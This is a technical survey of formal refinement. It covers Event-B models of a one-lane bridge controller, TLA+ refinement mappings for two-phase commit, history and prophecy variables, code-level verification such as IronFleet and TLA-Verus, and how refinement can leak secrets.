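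| Event | What happens | Guard | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML_out | A car drives from the mainland onto the bridge. | a + b < d and c = 0 | a := a + 1 |
| IL_in | A car reaches the island. | a > 0 | a := a − 1 and b := b + 1 |
| IL_out | A car leaves the island for the bridge. | a = 0 and b > 0 | b := b − 1 and c := c + 1 |
| ML_in | A car returns to the mainland. | c > 0 | c := c − 1 |

The new events IL_in and IL_out do not change a + b + c, so they are stuttering steps, which have no effect in the first model.

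New events must not be able to go on forever, because they could then postpone ML_out and ML_in indefinitely. The chapter rules this out with the variant 2a + b, where a is the number of cars heading to the island and b is the number on it. A car heading to the island has two new events left, arriving and leaving, and a car on the island has one, so each new event lowers the variant by one.

### Adding traffic lights

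Drivers cannot count the cars on the island, so the third model adds two lights, ml_light on the mainland and il_light on the island. It keeps a, b and c. Two invariants state what a green light means:

```
L1   ml_light = green  ⇒  a + b < d and c = 0
L2   il_light = green  ⇒  0 < b and a = 0
```

The guard of ML_out becomes ml_light = green, and the guard of IL_out becomes il_light = green. Two new events, ML_green and IL_green, turn a red light green when the conditions in L1 or L2 hold.

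The main proof obligations look like this on the bridge:

| Obligation | What the developer must prove | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant preservation | If an event occurs, every invariant is still true afterwards. | For IL_in, a + b + c = n implies (a − 1) + (b + 1) + c = n. |
| Guard strengthening | The refined guard implies the abstract one. | For ML_out in the second model, a + b < d, c = 0 and a + b + c = n imply n < d. |
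| Simulation | The refined action does only what the abstract action allows. | In the third model, ML_out must still set a to a + 1. |
| Well-definedness | Every expression has a value. | Sums always do. If the model counted the elements of a set of cars, that set would have to be finite. |
| Feasibility | A nondeterministic assignment has a possible result. | The bridge has no such assignments. If n could start anywhere in 0..d, that range would have to be non-empty. |
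| Decreasing variant | Every new event lowers the same natural number. | IL_in and IL_out both lower 2a + b. |

These obligations break forward simulation into small formulas, but they allow guards to become stronger, whereas forward simulation requires a concrete operation to work wherever the abstract one does. Since stronger guards could eventually block every event, the chapter includes a separate proof that some event is always possible.

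### A proof that fails

ML_out must preserve L2. Suppose both lights are green, with a = 0, b = 1 and c = 0. If a car now leaves the mainland, a becomes 1 while the island light is still green, but L2 requires a to be 0. The proof ends with the goal 1 = 0 and the hypothesis that both lights are green.

The chapter repairs this with another invariant:

```
L3   ml_light = red  or  il_light = red
```

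The hypotheses of the failed proof now contradict each other, so the proof succeeds. But the events ML_green and IL_green contain a mistake, since they do not preserve L3. Each has to turn the other light red. Otherwise, after a car crossed to the island under a green mainland light, the island light could turn green as well, and two drivers could enter the bridge from opposite ends.

Another proof fails when a car takes the last free place. With d = 3 and two cars already across, a third car brings a + b to 3, and L1 no longer allows a green mainland light. The chapter splits ML_out into two events, one of which handles the last place and turns the light red. IL_out needs a similar split for the last car on the island.

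Finding a variant is also a problem, because when the bridge is empty and the island is neither empty nor full, ML_green and IL_green could alternate forever, changing the lights too fast for anyone to pass. This shows why all new events must share one variant. ML_green lowers the number of red mainland lights from one to zero, and IL_green does the same for the island. If these two counts were separate variants, both events would pass the test, even though each undoes the other's progress.

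The solution is to add two flags, ml_pass and il_pass, one for each light, to record whether a car has passed that light since it last turned green. A light may turn green only if a car has passed the other one, and its own flag then becomes FALSE. The variant is the number of flags that are TRUE. The proof also needs two more invariants, which ensure that a light's flag is TRUE whenever the light is red.

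The table shows one possible trace for d = 3. Both lights start red and both flags start TRUE.

| Event | a | b | c | n | Mainland light | Island light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | red | red |
| ML_green | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | green | red |
| ML_out | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | green | red |
| ML_out | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | green | red |
| IL_in | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | green | red |
| ML_out (last place) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | red | red |
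| IL_in | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | red | red |
| IL_in | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | red | red |
| IL_green | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | red | green |
| IL_out | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | red | green |
| ML_in | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | red | green |

The model still has a practical flaw. After the last row, the mainland light may turn green again. If no more cars come from the mainland, the two drivers on the island will wait forever, because their light cannot change until a mainland car has passed. No proof obligation fails, because ML_out can occur even if it never does. The chapter suggests, as an exercise, turning a light green only when a car is waiting there.

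### Adding sensors and the controller

So far the lights respond to the true number of cars, which no controller can measure directly. The last refinement adds the sensors and separates the real numbers of cars, A, B and C, from the controller's counts, a, b and c. When a car drives off the mainland sensor onto the bridge, A rises immediately, but a rises only after the controller has processed the sensor's message. The chapter states the safety properties for the real cars: A = 0 or C = 0, and A + B + C ≤ d. The controller has to maintain them using slightly outdated counts.

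One invariant of this model is that no message from a sensor is still waiting when the next car reaches that sensor. This holds only if drivers wait for the software before they touch a sensor, or if the controller is always fast enough. Only the second condition is acceptable, so the chapter adds it to the requirements, and engineers have to check it when they install the system.

The model also assumes that drivers obey red lights. Abrial suggested in 2000 that developers add "daemons", events that represent failures, forged messages or long delays, and prove that the system works despite them. If the bridge model included a daemon for a driver who ignores a red light, the one-way property would no longer be provable.

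### Choosing the order of refinements

The order in which a developer introduces the requirements greatly affects the proof effort, because it determines how much each proof must cover at once. L1 contains d, a, b and c, so a developer who began with the traffic lights would need all four, and the events that change them, in the first model.

Kobayashi and Honiden (2012), in *Towards Refinement Strategy Planning for Event-B*, explain why a single requirement can bring in so much. A variable needs the sets that define its type. It also needs every event that changes it, since a later event may not change an existing variable in a way the abstract model did not allow. Their example is a library with three rules:

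- Only members may borrow books.
- Books on loan are not in the open stack.
- Reserved books are not in the open stack.

The first rule needs six elements: the books, the members, the loans and three events that change the loans. If the developer introduces the rules in the order above, the second and third add only one element each. Starting with the second rule means introducing seven elements at once.

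The method ranks all possible orders by their largest step, breaking ties by the next largest. In this small example, the largest steps of the best and worst orders differ by only one element. Kobayashi and Honiden acknowledge that counting elements is too rough a measure, since an event and a variable may not be equally difficult. They also assume that requirements and events stay the same once introduced, whereas the bridge model changes ML_out at every step. Their paper does not measure proof effort.

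Some evidence on effort comes from Mondex, an electronic purse whose refinement Cooper and colleagues had earlier proved in Z. In *An Incremental Development of the Mondex System in Event-B*, Butler and Yadav split the development into a series of small refinements, to which they attributed a "very high degree of automatic proof". Their explanation is plausible because each small step needs only a short gluing invariant, but they did not run a controlled comparison.

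Abrial's guidelines recommend modelling the physical system first and introducing the controller and its communication afterwards. Developers can then state the safety properties about real cars or trains before any software exists. *Improving the Reliability of Mobility Applications* (2018) describes a similar order for software. The developer first adds requirements until the model covers all of them (horizontal refinement), then refines the data (vertical refinement).

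A written plan that assigns each requirement to a refinement step is a good start. In *Event-B Agent*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) have a language model write one before any modelling begins. The plan will probably change. In the slides *Applying Event-B to Mondex* (2006), Butler and Yadav describe finding the gluing invariant as an iterative process done alongside proof, and they expected to revise the chain of refinements as they went. If a step needs many new invariants at once, inserting an intermediate model is worth trying.

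### Splitting a large model

Each refinement of the bridge adds variables and events, and in a larger system the proofs eventually become unwieldy. Abrial recommends splitting the model at that point. He prefers this to building the parts separately and combining them later, because by then the developer has already proved the system's global properties.

Butler and colleagues describe two ways to split a model. The shared-variable style, which suits concurrent programs, divides the events between the parts. On the bridge, the controller would get the events that process messages and change the lights, and the environment would get the movements of the cars. Both parts use the lights and the messages, so both keep a copy of those variables. Each part also receives "external" events that represent the other part's changes.

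The shared-event style divides the variables instead, and suits distributed programs that exchange messages. The event of a car passing a green light involves both the controller's light and the environment's car, so the developer splits it into two parts that must occur together, one checking the light and the other moving the car. Butler and colleagues use this style to split a metro model into trains, track and communication.

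After the split, different teams can refine the parts independently. A team could then develop the controller's code in B, but Abrial wrote in 2018 that no project had yet used Event-B and B one after the other. He noted that system engineers and software engineers usually have different cultures.

### Rodin, ProB and newer tools

Rodin is an open-source platform for writing and proving Event-B models. It generates the proof obligations, tries to prove them automatically and shows which part of the model each one came from, as Atelier B does. It can also use one of Atelier B's provers. Abrial's slides on the bridge (2009) come with a version of the model that Rodin can open.

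ProB complements proof by running models. Its animator lets the user choose possible events one at a time, as in the trace above, and its model checker searches the reachable states for errors. For d = 3, the first three bridge models have few states, so a complete search is practical. In the faulty version, the search would find that both lights can be green after four events. Proof covers every value of d, but a failed proof does not show how the system could reach the bad state.

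Rodin often applies several proof rules in one step, which makes its proofs hard to follow. Engels, Gruteser and Leuschel therefore built an interactive prover into ProB, originally for teaching (*Encoding Event-B Proof Rules in Prolog*, 2026). It treats each unproved formula as a state and each proof rule as a possible event, so users can explore a proof as they would a model. One of their examples is a Mars rover whose invariant limits the radiation at its position. Proving that the invariant is well-defined means showing that "radiation" is a function and that the rover's position is in its domain.

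The prover covers all but 12 of Rodin's 659 standard rules, while Rodin's own Java code lacks 71 of them. The prover has about 4,200 lines of code, compared with about 50,000 for the Java code. Users can also replay an exported proof in Rodin as a second check by separate software. This check is incomplete, because Rodin cannot reproduce some simplification steps and accepts them as "reviewed". It would also miss an unsound rule that both programs contain. The automatic search so far finds only short proofs, and the developers have not yet compared its speed with Rodin's.

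*pyeb* (Cataño, 2025) is for programmers who are put off by Event-B's mathematical notation. They write the model as Python classes, and pyeb generates proof obligations and passes them to Z3, an automatic solver. Cataño selected seven of Abrial's models of sequential algorithms and verified five of them, including binary search and the integer square root. The Python versions were between 99 and 180 lines long. He left out sorting and reversing because pyeb does not support some of Event-B's operators on sets and relations.

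pyeb does not generate well-definedness obligations and relies on Z3's types instead. This is a weaker check. In the binary search model, Z3 treats the array as a function on all integers, so reading an entry outside the array's bounds is not a type error. Rodin would require a proof that the position is within bounds.

Neither pyeb nor Rodin's standard obligations can determine whether the drivers on the island will ever cross, because that question concerns whole runs of the system and requires temporal logic. *TREBL* (2025) presents such a logic for Event-B and reports that the integration of its proof rules into Rodin was almost finished.

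## Proving that one distributed design implements another in TLA+

Leslie Lamport designed TLA+, named after the "temporal logic of actions", for concurrent and distributed systems. Engineers at companies such as Amazon, Intel and Microsoft have used it. A single TLA+ formula can describe whole runs of a system, including whether a driver on the island ever crosses the bridge. Abstract and detailed designs are both written as formulas, and a detailed design implements an abstract one if its formula implies the other.

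### Behaviours, stuttering and fairness

In TLA+, a state gives a value to every possible variable, including those that a particular specification never mentions. A behaviour is an infinite sequence of states, and two successive states form a step. A specification is a formula that is true of some behaviours and false of others. Its usual form is

Init ∧ □[Next]_v

Init describes the first state. Next describes a step and is called an action. As in Z, a prime marks a variable's value after the step. The box □ means "always", and v lists the specification's variables. The brackets mean that each step either satisfies Next or is a stuttering step, which leaves v unchanged.

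In *Prophecy Made Simple*, Lamport and Merz (2020) use clocks to explain why stuttering is needed. Let next(hr) be 1 when hr is 12, and hr + 1 otherwise.

```
HourClock     hr = 12  ∧  □[ hr′ = next(hr) ]_hr

HourMinute    hr = 12  ∧  min = 0  ∧
              □[ min′ = (min + 1) mod 60  ∧
                 hr′ = (if min = 59 then next(hr) else hr) ]_⟨hr, min⟩
```

A clock that also shows minutes should count as an hour clock, since the specification of an hour clock doesn't forbid a minute display. But 59 of every 60 steps of HourMinute leave hr unchanged. If HourClock required hr to change at every step, the step from 12:00 to 12:01 would violate it. The brackets allow that step as a stuttering step of HourClock, and the step from 12:59 to 1:00 satisfies hr′ = next(hr). So every behaviour that satisfies HourMinute also satisfies HourClock, and HourMinute ⇒ HourClock is a theorem. On a Microsoft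 Research page, Lamport recalls realising in 1983 that all specifications should allow stuttering steps.

Every behaviour is infinite, so a system that has stopped is one that stutters forever. Both formulas therefore allow a clock that stops. A fairness condition excludes this. Weak fairness, WF_v(A), requires that if a step of A that changes v stays possible forever from some point on, such a step eventually occurs. Strong fairness, SF_v(A), requires this even if the step is only possible infinitely often, with interruptions. Adding weak fairness of its ticks to HourClock makes the clock run forever, and HourMinute then needs its own fairness condition to imply the strengthened HourClock.

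### Refinement mappings

Most specifications also use internal variables, which help describe the system but are invisible to users. TLA+ hides them with a form of "there exists". A behaviour satisfies the specification with a variable z hidden if some sequence of values for z, one for each state, would make the behaviour satisfy the full formula.

To prove that a concrete specification implements an abstract one, the developer has to supply values for the abstract internal variables. A refinement mapping does this with an expression for each of them, written in terms of the concrete variables. It extends Hoare's abstraction function to concurrent systems. With 1 for the concrete specification, 2 for the abstract one and Inv for an invariant of the concrete one, the proof conditions are:

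```
start       Init₁  ⇒  Init₂, with the mapping applied

step        Inv ∧ Inv′ ∧ Next₁  ⇒  Next₂, with the mapping applied,
                                   or no abstract variable changes

fairness    Spec₁  ⇒  the fairness conditions of Spec₂,
                      with the mapping applied
```

The first two conditions resemble forward simulation with a gluing invariant that relates each concrete state to exactly one abstract state. A concrete system that stutters forever satisfies both, so only the fairness condition can require progress.

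### Two-phase commit

When a transaction changes data in several databases, either all of them must make the change permanent (commit) or all must drop it (abort). Lamport's video course on TLA+ specifies this requirement in one module and a protocol for meeting it in another. This account follows the copies in OSInet's *TCommit* and *TwoPhase*.

The abstract specification, TCommit, has a single variable, rmState, which gives the state of each database, or resource manager. All start as "working". A step changes one resource manager r:

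- Prepare(r) takes r from working to prepared.
- Decide(r) takes r from prepared to committed if every resource manager is prepared or committed. It can also take r from working or prepared to aborted if none has committed.

A real resource manager cannot inspect all the others in one instant, as Decide does. Two-phase commit therefore adds a transaction manager that collects messages and announces the result. It has three more variables. The variable tmState is "init" until the transaction manager decides and "done" afterwards, tmPrepared is the set of resource managers known to be prepared, and msgs is the set of all messages sent so far.

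| Action | Condition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| RMPrepare(r) | r is working | r becomes prepared and sends "Prepared" |
| RMChooseToAbort(r) | r is working | r becomes aborted |
| TMRcvPrepared(r) | tmState = init, and r has sent "Prepared" | r joins tmPrepared |
| TMCommit | tmState = init, and tmPrepared contains everyone | tmState becomes done; "Commit" joins msgs |
| TMAbort | tmState = init | tmState becomes done; "Abort" joins msgs |
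| RMRcvCommitMsg(r) | "Commit" is in msgs | r becomes committed |
| RMRcvAbortMsg(r) | "Abort" is in msgs | r becomes aborted |

Messages never leave msgs, but no process has to receive one, so the model needs no separate event for a lost message.

The mapping sets the abstract rmState equal to the concrete rmState and ignores the other three variables. The transaction manager's three actions then become stuttering steps of TCommit. Each of the other actions must match Prepare or Decide, or leave rmState unchanged.

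Consider RMRcvCommitMsg(r). It sets r to committed, so it has to match the first case of Decide(r), which requires r to be prepared and every resource manager to be prepared or committed. The action's own condition is only that "Commit" is in msgs. Taken alone, this would allow a working resource manager to commit, which TCommit forbids. The proof needs an invariant to exclude such states:

```
I1   every member of tmPrepared has sent "Prepared"
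I2   tmState = init  ⇒  msgs contains neither "Commit" nor "Abort"
I3   r has sent "Prepared", and "Abort" is not in msgs
        ⇒  r is prepared or committed
I4   "Commit" is in msgs
        ⇒  tmPrepared contains everyone, and "Abort" is not in msgs
```

Suppose "Commit" is in msgs. By I4, tmPrepared contains every resource manager and msgs contains no "Abort" message. By I1, every resource manager has sent "Prepared", and by I3, each is prepared or committed. If r is prepared, the step is the first case of Decide(r). If r has already committed, rmState does not change and the step stutters.

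The developer must also prove that every action preserves the invariant. For instance, TMCommit preserves I4 because it requires tmPrepared to contain every resource manager, and because I2 guarantees that no "Abort" message exists while tmState is init. RMChooseToAbort preserves I3 because a resource manager that is still working cannot have sent "Prepared" if there is no "Abort" message.

A developer might instead treat the transaction as committed as soon as the transaction manager decides to commit, and map every resource manager to "committed" once "Commit" is in msgs. The table compares the two mappings for two resource managers, and each pair gives their abstract states.

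| Concrete step | Correct mapping | Wrong mapping |
|---|---|---|
| start | working, working | working, working |
| RMPrepare(1) | prepared, working | prepared, working |
| RMPrepare(2) | prepared, prepared | prepared, prepared |
| TMRcvPrepared(1), then (2) | no change | no change |
| TMCommit | no change | **committed, committed** |
| RMRcvCommitMsg(1) | committed, prepared | no change |
| RMRcvCommitMsg(2) | committed, committed | no change |

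Under the wrong mapping, TMCommit changes both abstract states at once, but a step of TCommit can change only one, so the step condition fails even though the protocol is correct. If users can see rmState, the mapping is also wrong because a mapping must leave visible variables unchanged.

Neither specification contains a fairness condition, so the theorem covers only what the protocol must never do. If the transaction manager crashes before it decides, prepared resource managers may wait forever, and both specifications allow this behaviour.

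### When no mapping exists

One specification may implement another even though no refinement mapping exists between them. *The Existence of Refinement Mappings* (Abadi and Lamport, 1988) gives three reasons why this can happen. In each case, the remedy is to add an auxiliary variable to the concrete specification. This variable does not restrict the behavior of the other variables, and it does not have to be implemented because it exists only for the proof.

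**The abstract specification stores more about the past.** The module that kept only a sum s and a count n implements the module that kept a bag b of readings, but no expression in s and n can recover the bag. The solution is to add a history variable h, which starts as the empty bag, and have Enter also add each new reading to it. The mapping can then give b the value h. Lamport and Merz use nearly the same example, with a sequence of inputs instead of a bag.

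**The abstract specification makes a choice earlier.** This was the problem with the early and late modules, where a user calls Pick and then Reveal and receives 0 or 1. In TLA+, the visible variables are `busy`, which is true between the two calls, and `out`, which holds the last output. The early module also has an internal variable `c`, which holds its choice while `busy` is true and "none" otherwise.

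```
Early   Pick       ¬busy ∧ busy′ ∧ out′ = out ∧ c′ ∈ {0, 1}
        Reveal     busy ∧ ¬busy′ ∧ out′ = c ∧ c′ = none

Late    Pick       ¬busy ∧ busy′ ∧ out′ = out
        Reveal(i)  busy ∧ ¬busy′ ∧ out′ = i          for i = 0 or 1
```

Like forward simulation, a mapping would need a value for c right after Pick, which is too early. A history variable would not help, because the past does not determine the next output. The remedy is a prophecy variable p, which predicts the next output:

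```
Late with p   initially    p ∈ {0, 1}
              Pick         as before, and p′ = p
              Reveal(i)    as before, and p = i ∧ p′ ∈ {0, 1}

Mapping       c  ←  if busy then p else none
```

Pick changes the mapped c from none to p, which is 0 or 1, as the early Pick requires. Reveal(i) can occur only if p = i, so it outputs the mapped value of c and then resets c to none. Here is a run with the outputs 1 and 0:

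| Step | busy | out | p | Mapped c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | false | 0 | 1 | none |
| Pick | true | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Reveal(1) | false | 1 | 0 | none |
| Pick | true | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reveal(0) | false | 0 | 1 | none |

Hiding p gives back the late module's original specification, even with the condition p = i, because p may take either value initially and after each Reveal. For every run of the original module, some sequence of values for p therefore predicts all the outputs correctly. Unlike backward simulation, adding p lets the developer keep an ordinary mapping.

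**The concrete specification takes fewer steps.** An hour clock implements an hour-and-minute clock with its minutes hidden, since both show the same hours. But the abstract clock takes 59 internal steps between changes of the hour, and the hour clock may take none. Adding a stuttering variable s to the hour clock supplies the missing steps. The variable starts at 0, jumps to 59, and counts down to 1 while hr stays the same. The next step changes the hour and resets s to 0. The mapping sets min to 0 when s = 0 and to 60 − s otherwise, so min runs from 0 to 59.

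Lamport and Merz also describe a realistic case, a simplified version of an algorithm by Yehuda Afek and colleagues for taking a snapshot of shared memory. Each writer has its own register. A reader reads the registers one by one, repeating the pass until two in a row give the same values. In the abstract specification, the reader takes the whole snapshot in a single instant, so the mapping has to match that instant to a point in the run.

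Suppose a writer w writes a new value just after the reader, on its second pass, has reread w's register. If nobody else writes, the two passes agree and the reader returns w's old value, so the read must take effect at an instant before w's write. But if another writer changes a register that the reader has not yet reached, the passes differ and the reader has to continue. It then returns w's new value, so the instant must come after w's write. When w writes, which instant is right depends on steps that have not yet happened. Lamport and Merz therefore add a prophecy variable that predicts which snapshot the reader will return, and a stuttering variable that adds a step at which the read takes effect.

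### The completeness theorem

According to Abadi and Lamport's publication page, prophecy variables grew out of an example by Jim Saxe that history variables could not handle. Lamport suspected that the two kinds together would always be enough, and Abadi found that this was true under some extra conditions. Their theorem, which appeared in a journal in 1991, applies when a specification S1 implements a specification S2. It guarantees that one can add history and prophecy variables to S1 and obtain a refinement mapping to S2, provided that:

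- **S1 is machine closed.** Its fairness conditions must not forbid any finite beginning of a run that its initial condition and steps allow.
- **S2 has finite invisible nondeterminism.** After any finite part of a visible run, only finitely many internal histories can be possible.
- **S2 is internally continuous.** If S2 forbids a complete behaviour, one must be able to tell this from its visible part, which may be infinite, together with a finite portion of the complete behaviour.

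An example from Abadi and Lamport shows why the finiteness condition matters. In S1, a visible counter x starts at 0, goes up by one at a time and eventually stops. S2 starts by setting an internal variable y to any natural number, then lowers y each time x rises, until y is 0. Both allow the same visible runs, but S2 has infinitely many initial choices for y, and the prophecy variables of the 1988 paper cannot make such a choice. The abstract module with Tick in the discussion of data refinement had a similar infinite choice.

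Those original prophecy variables resembled history variables running backwards in time. Lamport and Merz report that they never managed to use them on a realistic example. Their newer version, used above, predicts which of several actions will happen next and can also hold a queue or set of predictions. For the counter, they use a prophecy constant n, an unknown number that x never exceeds, and map y to n − x.

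With history variables, stuttering variables and prophecy constants, none of the three conditions is needed. Lamport and Merz assume only that S1 has the usual form of specification and that the language is sufficiently expressive. They adapted the proof from Wim Hesselink's work on "eternity variables". The proof uses a constant that predicts the whole behaviour and a history variable that counts the steps, so the mapping can look up the right abstract state. They do not recommend this method in practice, because it hides an argument about whole behaviours inside impossibly complicated states.

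### Checking a mapping with TLC and proving it with TLAPS

In TLA+, the claim that one design implements another takes two lines. For the early and late modules, the developer would add these to the version of the late module with p:

```
E == INSTANCE Early WITH c <- IF busy THEN p ELSE none
THEOREM Spec => E!Spec
```

The first line imports the early module, substituting the mapping for c. *Auxiliary Variables in TLA+* (Lamport and Merz, 2017), a longer guide for engineers, describes how to test such a theorem with the model checker TLC and prove it with the proof system TLAPS.

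TLC needs a finite model, so the developer fixes the number of resource managers or replaces the integers with a small set. TLC then explores every reachable state and checks every step against the abstract specification. For two-phase commit with six resource managers, TLC explored 50,816 states in a little over a minute on a 1 GHz computer. The developer does not have to find an invariant like I1–I4, because TLC only visits reachable states.

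A failed check produces a run that leads to the error. If TMCommit lacked the condition on tmPrepared, a shortest such run would have two steps: the transaction manager sends "Commit" at once, and a working resource manager receives it and commits. A successful check shows that the mapping works for six resource managers but does not guarantee that it works for seven.

TLAPS can prove the theorem for any number. As Zhou and Tripakis (2025), in *Towards Language Model Guided TLA+ Proof Automation*, explain, the developer writes a proof as a tree of claims and breaks each claim down until automatic provers such as Z3 or Zenon can prove the pieces. The top level of a proof for two-phase commit could be:

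```
1.  TPInit ⇒ Inv ∧ TCInit
2.  Inv ∧ [TPNext]_vars ⇒ Inv′
3.  Inv ∧ [TPNext]_vars ⇒ [TCNext]_rmState
4.  Therefore TPSpec ⇒ TCSpec, by 1–3 and temporal logic
```

TP stands for the protocol, TC for transaction commit and vars for the protocol's four variables. Claim 3 includes the argument about RMRcvCommitMsg. The main difficulty is finding an invariant strong enough for claims 2 and 3. A sensible first step is to test candidates with TLC. AI agents in Cheng, Tang and colleagues' *TLAPS-Bench* (2026) also test candidates this way, and the best model proved 31 of 70 properties of real-world systems.

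### From the design to the code

Even a complete TLAPS proof covers only the design, not the code that implements it. Lamport separates the two deliberately because he holds that algorithms are not programs and should not be written in a programming language. But programmers can then change the code without anyone updating the specification, and standard TLA+ tools will not detect the mismatch. In *TLA-Verus*, Strelbytska, Mészáros and colleagues (2026) identify the two main weaknesses of TLA+ as this drift and its limited support for proving that something eventually happens.

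IronFleet, a Microsoft project from 2015, extended the proof to the code. Its developers worked in Dafny with three layers. The top layer specifies the service as if it ran on a single machine. The middle layer describes the distributed protocol as a state machine of hosts and messages, and a refinement mapping links it to the top layer. The bottom layer is the program that each host runs, and the developers proved that each pass through its main loop carries out a step of the protocol.

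Hosts run at the same time, so their operations can interleave in many ways. The developers required each pass to receive all its messages before sending any, which let them reorder the operations in the proof and treat each pass as a single step. They also embedded temporal logic in Dafny to prove that the systems make progress.

The IronFleet project built a replication service based on the Paxos protocol and a key-value store divided among several machines. Developing the method and both systems took about 3.7 person-years, so a second project that reused the method might need less. The work produced roughly 5,100 lines of executable code and 39,000 lines of proof, or almost eight lines of proof for each line of code.

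Trace validation takes much less work but gives a much weaker guarantee. Programmers make the code record its steps while it runs, and TLC then searches for a behaviour of the specification that matches the record. If the record leaves out some variables, TLC looks for values that fit. Suppose the record of a two-phase commit system shows that resource manager 1 committed while resource manager 2 was still working. No behaviour of the protocol matches this, so the code, the specification or the logging is wrong. A match covers only the recorded run, so other runs may still violate the specification.

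Strelbytska and colleagues take a different approach and move the specification closer to the code. They translate TLA+ into Verus, a verifier for programs in the language Rust, where a specification, a program and its proof can share one file. They started with 16,459 pairs of a specification and a property, and tried two methods of translation:

| | Fixed translation program | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
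| Usable translations | 5,160 | 12,352 |
| Proofs found | 3,094 | 492, from a sample of 500 |

The sample contained only problems already proved in the other translation, so 492 out of 500 overstates how often a proof would succeed across all 12,352. Anthropic's Opus wrote the proofs and Verus checked them. Scripts prevented the prover from changing the specification or adding false assumptions, and a second model reviewed the proofs and any claim that a property was false.

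These proofs are about the translated specification. The agents could repair specifications that relied on unstated assumptions, and another language model judged whether the result was faithful to the original, so a proof could be correct even if the translation was wrong. Strelbytska and colleagues also leave to future work the task of proving that a program implements the translated specification. Verus supports such proofs, and Anvil, the earlier project whose temporal logic library they build on, has already used them to connect specifications to code for controllers that manage clusters of computers in Kubernetes.

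## Properties that refinement can destroy

A chain of correct refinements guarantees only the kinds of properties that the definition of refinement covers. Weakest preconditions describe what must be true when a program ends, but not what an observer can infer from the result, how likely each result is or how long the program takes. *A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems* (2009) says that refinement preserves the properties that a specification describes, but not properties of the specification itself. A developer who needs a property that refinement does not preserve has to put it into the specification or use a stricter definition of refinement.

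### A correct refinement that leaks a secret

Suppose a program has a secret bit h and a public bit v, and the specification lets the program set v to 0 or 1 freely. Someone who sees v learns nothing about h. Now the developer replaces the free choice with v := h. For any postcondition R,

```
wp(choose v freely, R)  =  (R with 0 for v)  ∧  (R with 1 for v)
wp(v := h, R)           =   R with h for v
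```

Since h is 0 or 1, the upper condition implies the lower one, so the step is a valid refinement. But v now reveals the secret. According to *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011), Jacob showed in 1989 that refinement can lose security in this way. The problem is now known as the refinement paradox.

Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, explain what goes wrong. Most properties in program verification are about single runs, such as "the program never writes to the network after reading a file". A system has such a property if each of its runs does. Refinement removes runs, and removing runs cannot make the remaining ones bad. But secrecy depends on which runs exist together:

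| Secret h | Values of v in the specification | Value of v after the refinement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 |

Both remaining runs were allowed before. The leak comes from removing the others, because an observer who sees v = 1 can now exclude h = 0. Clarkson and Schneider call a property of a whole set of runs a hyperproperty. They show that refinement preserves exactly those hyperproperties that are "subset closed", meaning that a system with the property keeps it after losing some of its runs.

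Removing runs can break the policy "the possible values of v are the same for every h", but it preserves a stricter policy called observational determinism. This policy requires that any two runs that look the same to a public observer at the start continue to look the same. Only a pair of runs that later differ can violate it, and removing runs never creates such a pair. The free choice of v does not satisfy the stricter policy, so the developer first has to replace it with a specific assignment, such as v := 0. Later refinements then preserve the policy, provided they do not let the observer see anything new.

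One can prove observational determinism by running two copies of the program side by side, with the same public inputs but different secrets, and proving that their public variables always agree. This is an ordinary invariant proof. It fails for v := h, because v gets different values when h = 0 in one copy and h = 1 in the other.

### Recording what an observer does not know

Observational determinism excludes any visible choice, even a harmless one. Morgan (2007), in *The Shadow Knows*, allows such choices and changes the definition of refinement instead. The observer knows the program text and sees the variable v, but not the hidden variable h. Morgan adds a variable H, the "shadow" of h, which contains every value that h could have given what the observer knows. An assignment to v removes from H the values inconsistent with what the observer sees, and an assignment to h updates each value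 in H.

A refinement must still produce only values of v and h that the specification allowed. In addition, for each such result, H must contain at least the values it had in the specification, so the observer may become more ignorant but never less. If H starts as {0, 1}, these programs end as follows:

| Program | H at the end |
|---|---|
| choose v freely | {0, 1} |
| v := h | only the actual value of h |
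| v := h; v := 0 | only the actual value of h |
| choose h freely, in one indivisible step | {0, 1} |
| either run h := 0 or run h := 1 | only the actual value of h |

The step from the first program to the second is no longer a refinement, because H shrinks.

The third and fifth rows assume an observer who remembers old values of v and sees which branch runs. Morgan argues that stepwise development requires this assumption. Consider v := h; v := 0, followed by a free choice of v. The free choice overwrites v anyway, so a developer may delete v := 0. The developer may then refine the free choice to skip, since leaving v unchanged is one of the allowed choices. This leaves v := h, which leaks. Both steps involve only v, and Morgan wants such steps to stay valid without the developer having to search the rest of the program for secrets. Since refinement must not introduce a leak, the original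 program must already count as leaking. The method therefore rejects some programs that would be safe against an observer who sees only the final value of v.

Morgan used the shadow to derive Rivest's protocol for oblivious transfer, in which a receiver obtains one of two messages and the sender does not learn which. Kammüller (2024), in *Shadowing the Isabelle Insider and Infrastructure Framework*, formalised the idea in Isabelle and derived conditions under which a refinement is secure.

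Data refinement makes secrecy harder to preserve. Guanciale, Baumann and colleagues (2022), in *A Case Study in Information Flow Refinement for Low Level Systems*, study a separation kernel, which isolates programs running on the same machine. New state variables in a more detailed model may give an observer new information, for instance through a side channel that the abstract model could not represent. *On compositional information flow aware refinement* reports that if refinement may change both the data and what the observer sees, two secure refinements may not combine into a secure refinement of the two programs run in sequence. The proposed repair adds preconditions and postconditions that relate pairs of runs.

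*Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems* (2025) counts a refinement as security-preserving only if it keeps the "unwinding conditions", which are conditions on individual steps that together imply secrecy for whole runs.

### A free choice is not a fair coin

The shadow H records which values of h are possible but not how likely they are. If v equals h in 99% of runs, both values of h remain in H, although the observer can guess h correctly almost every time.

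Ordinary refinement ignores probability too. A program that always returns heads refines one that may return heads or tails. An early version might happen to choose randomly, so testing may not reveal that the choice was free rather than random. A later refinement could then replace the random choice with a fixed result.

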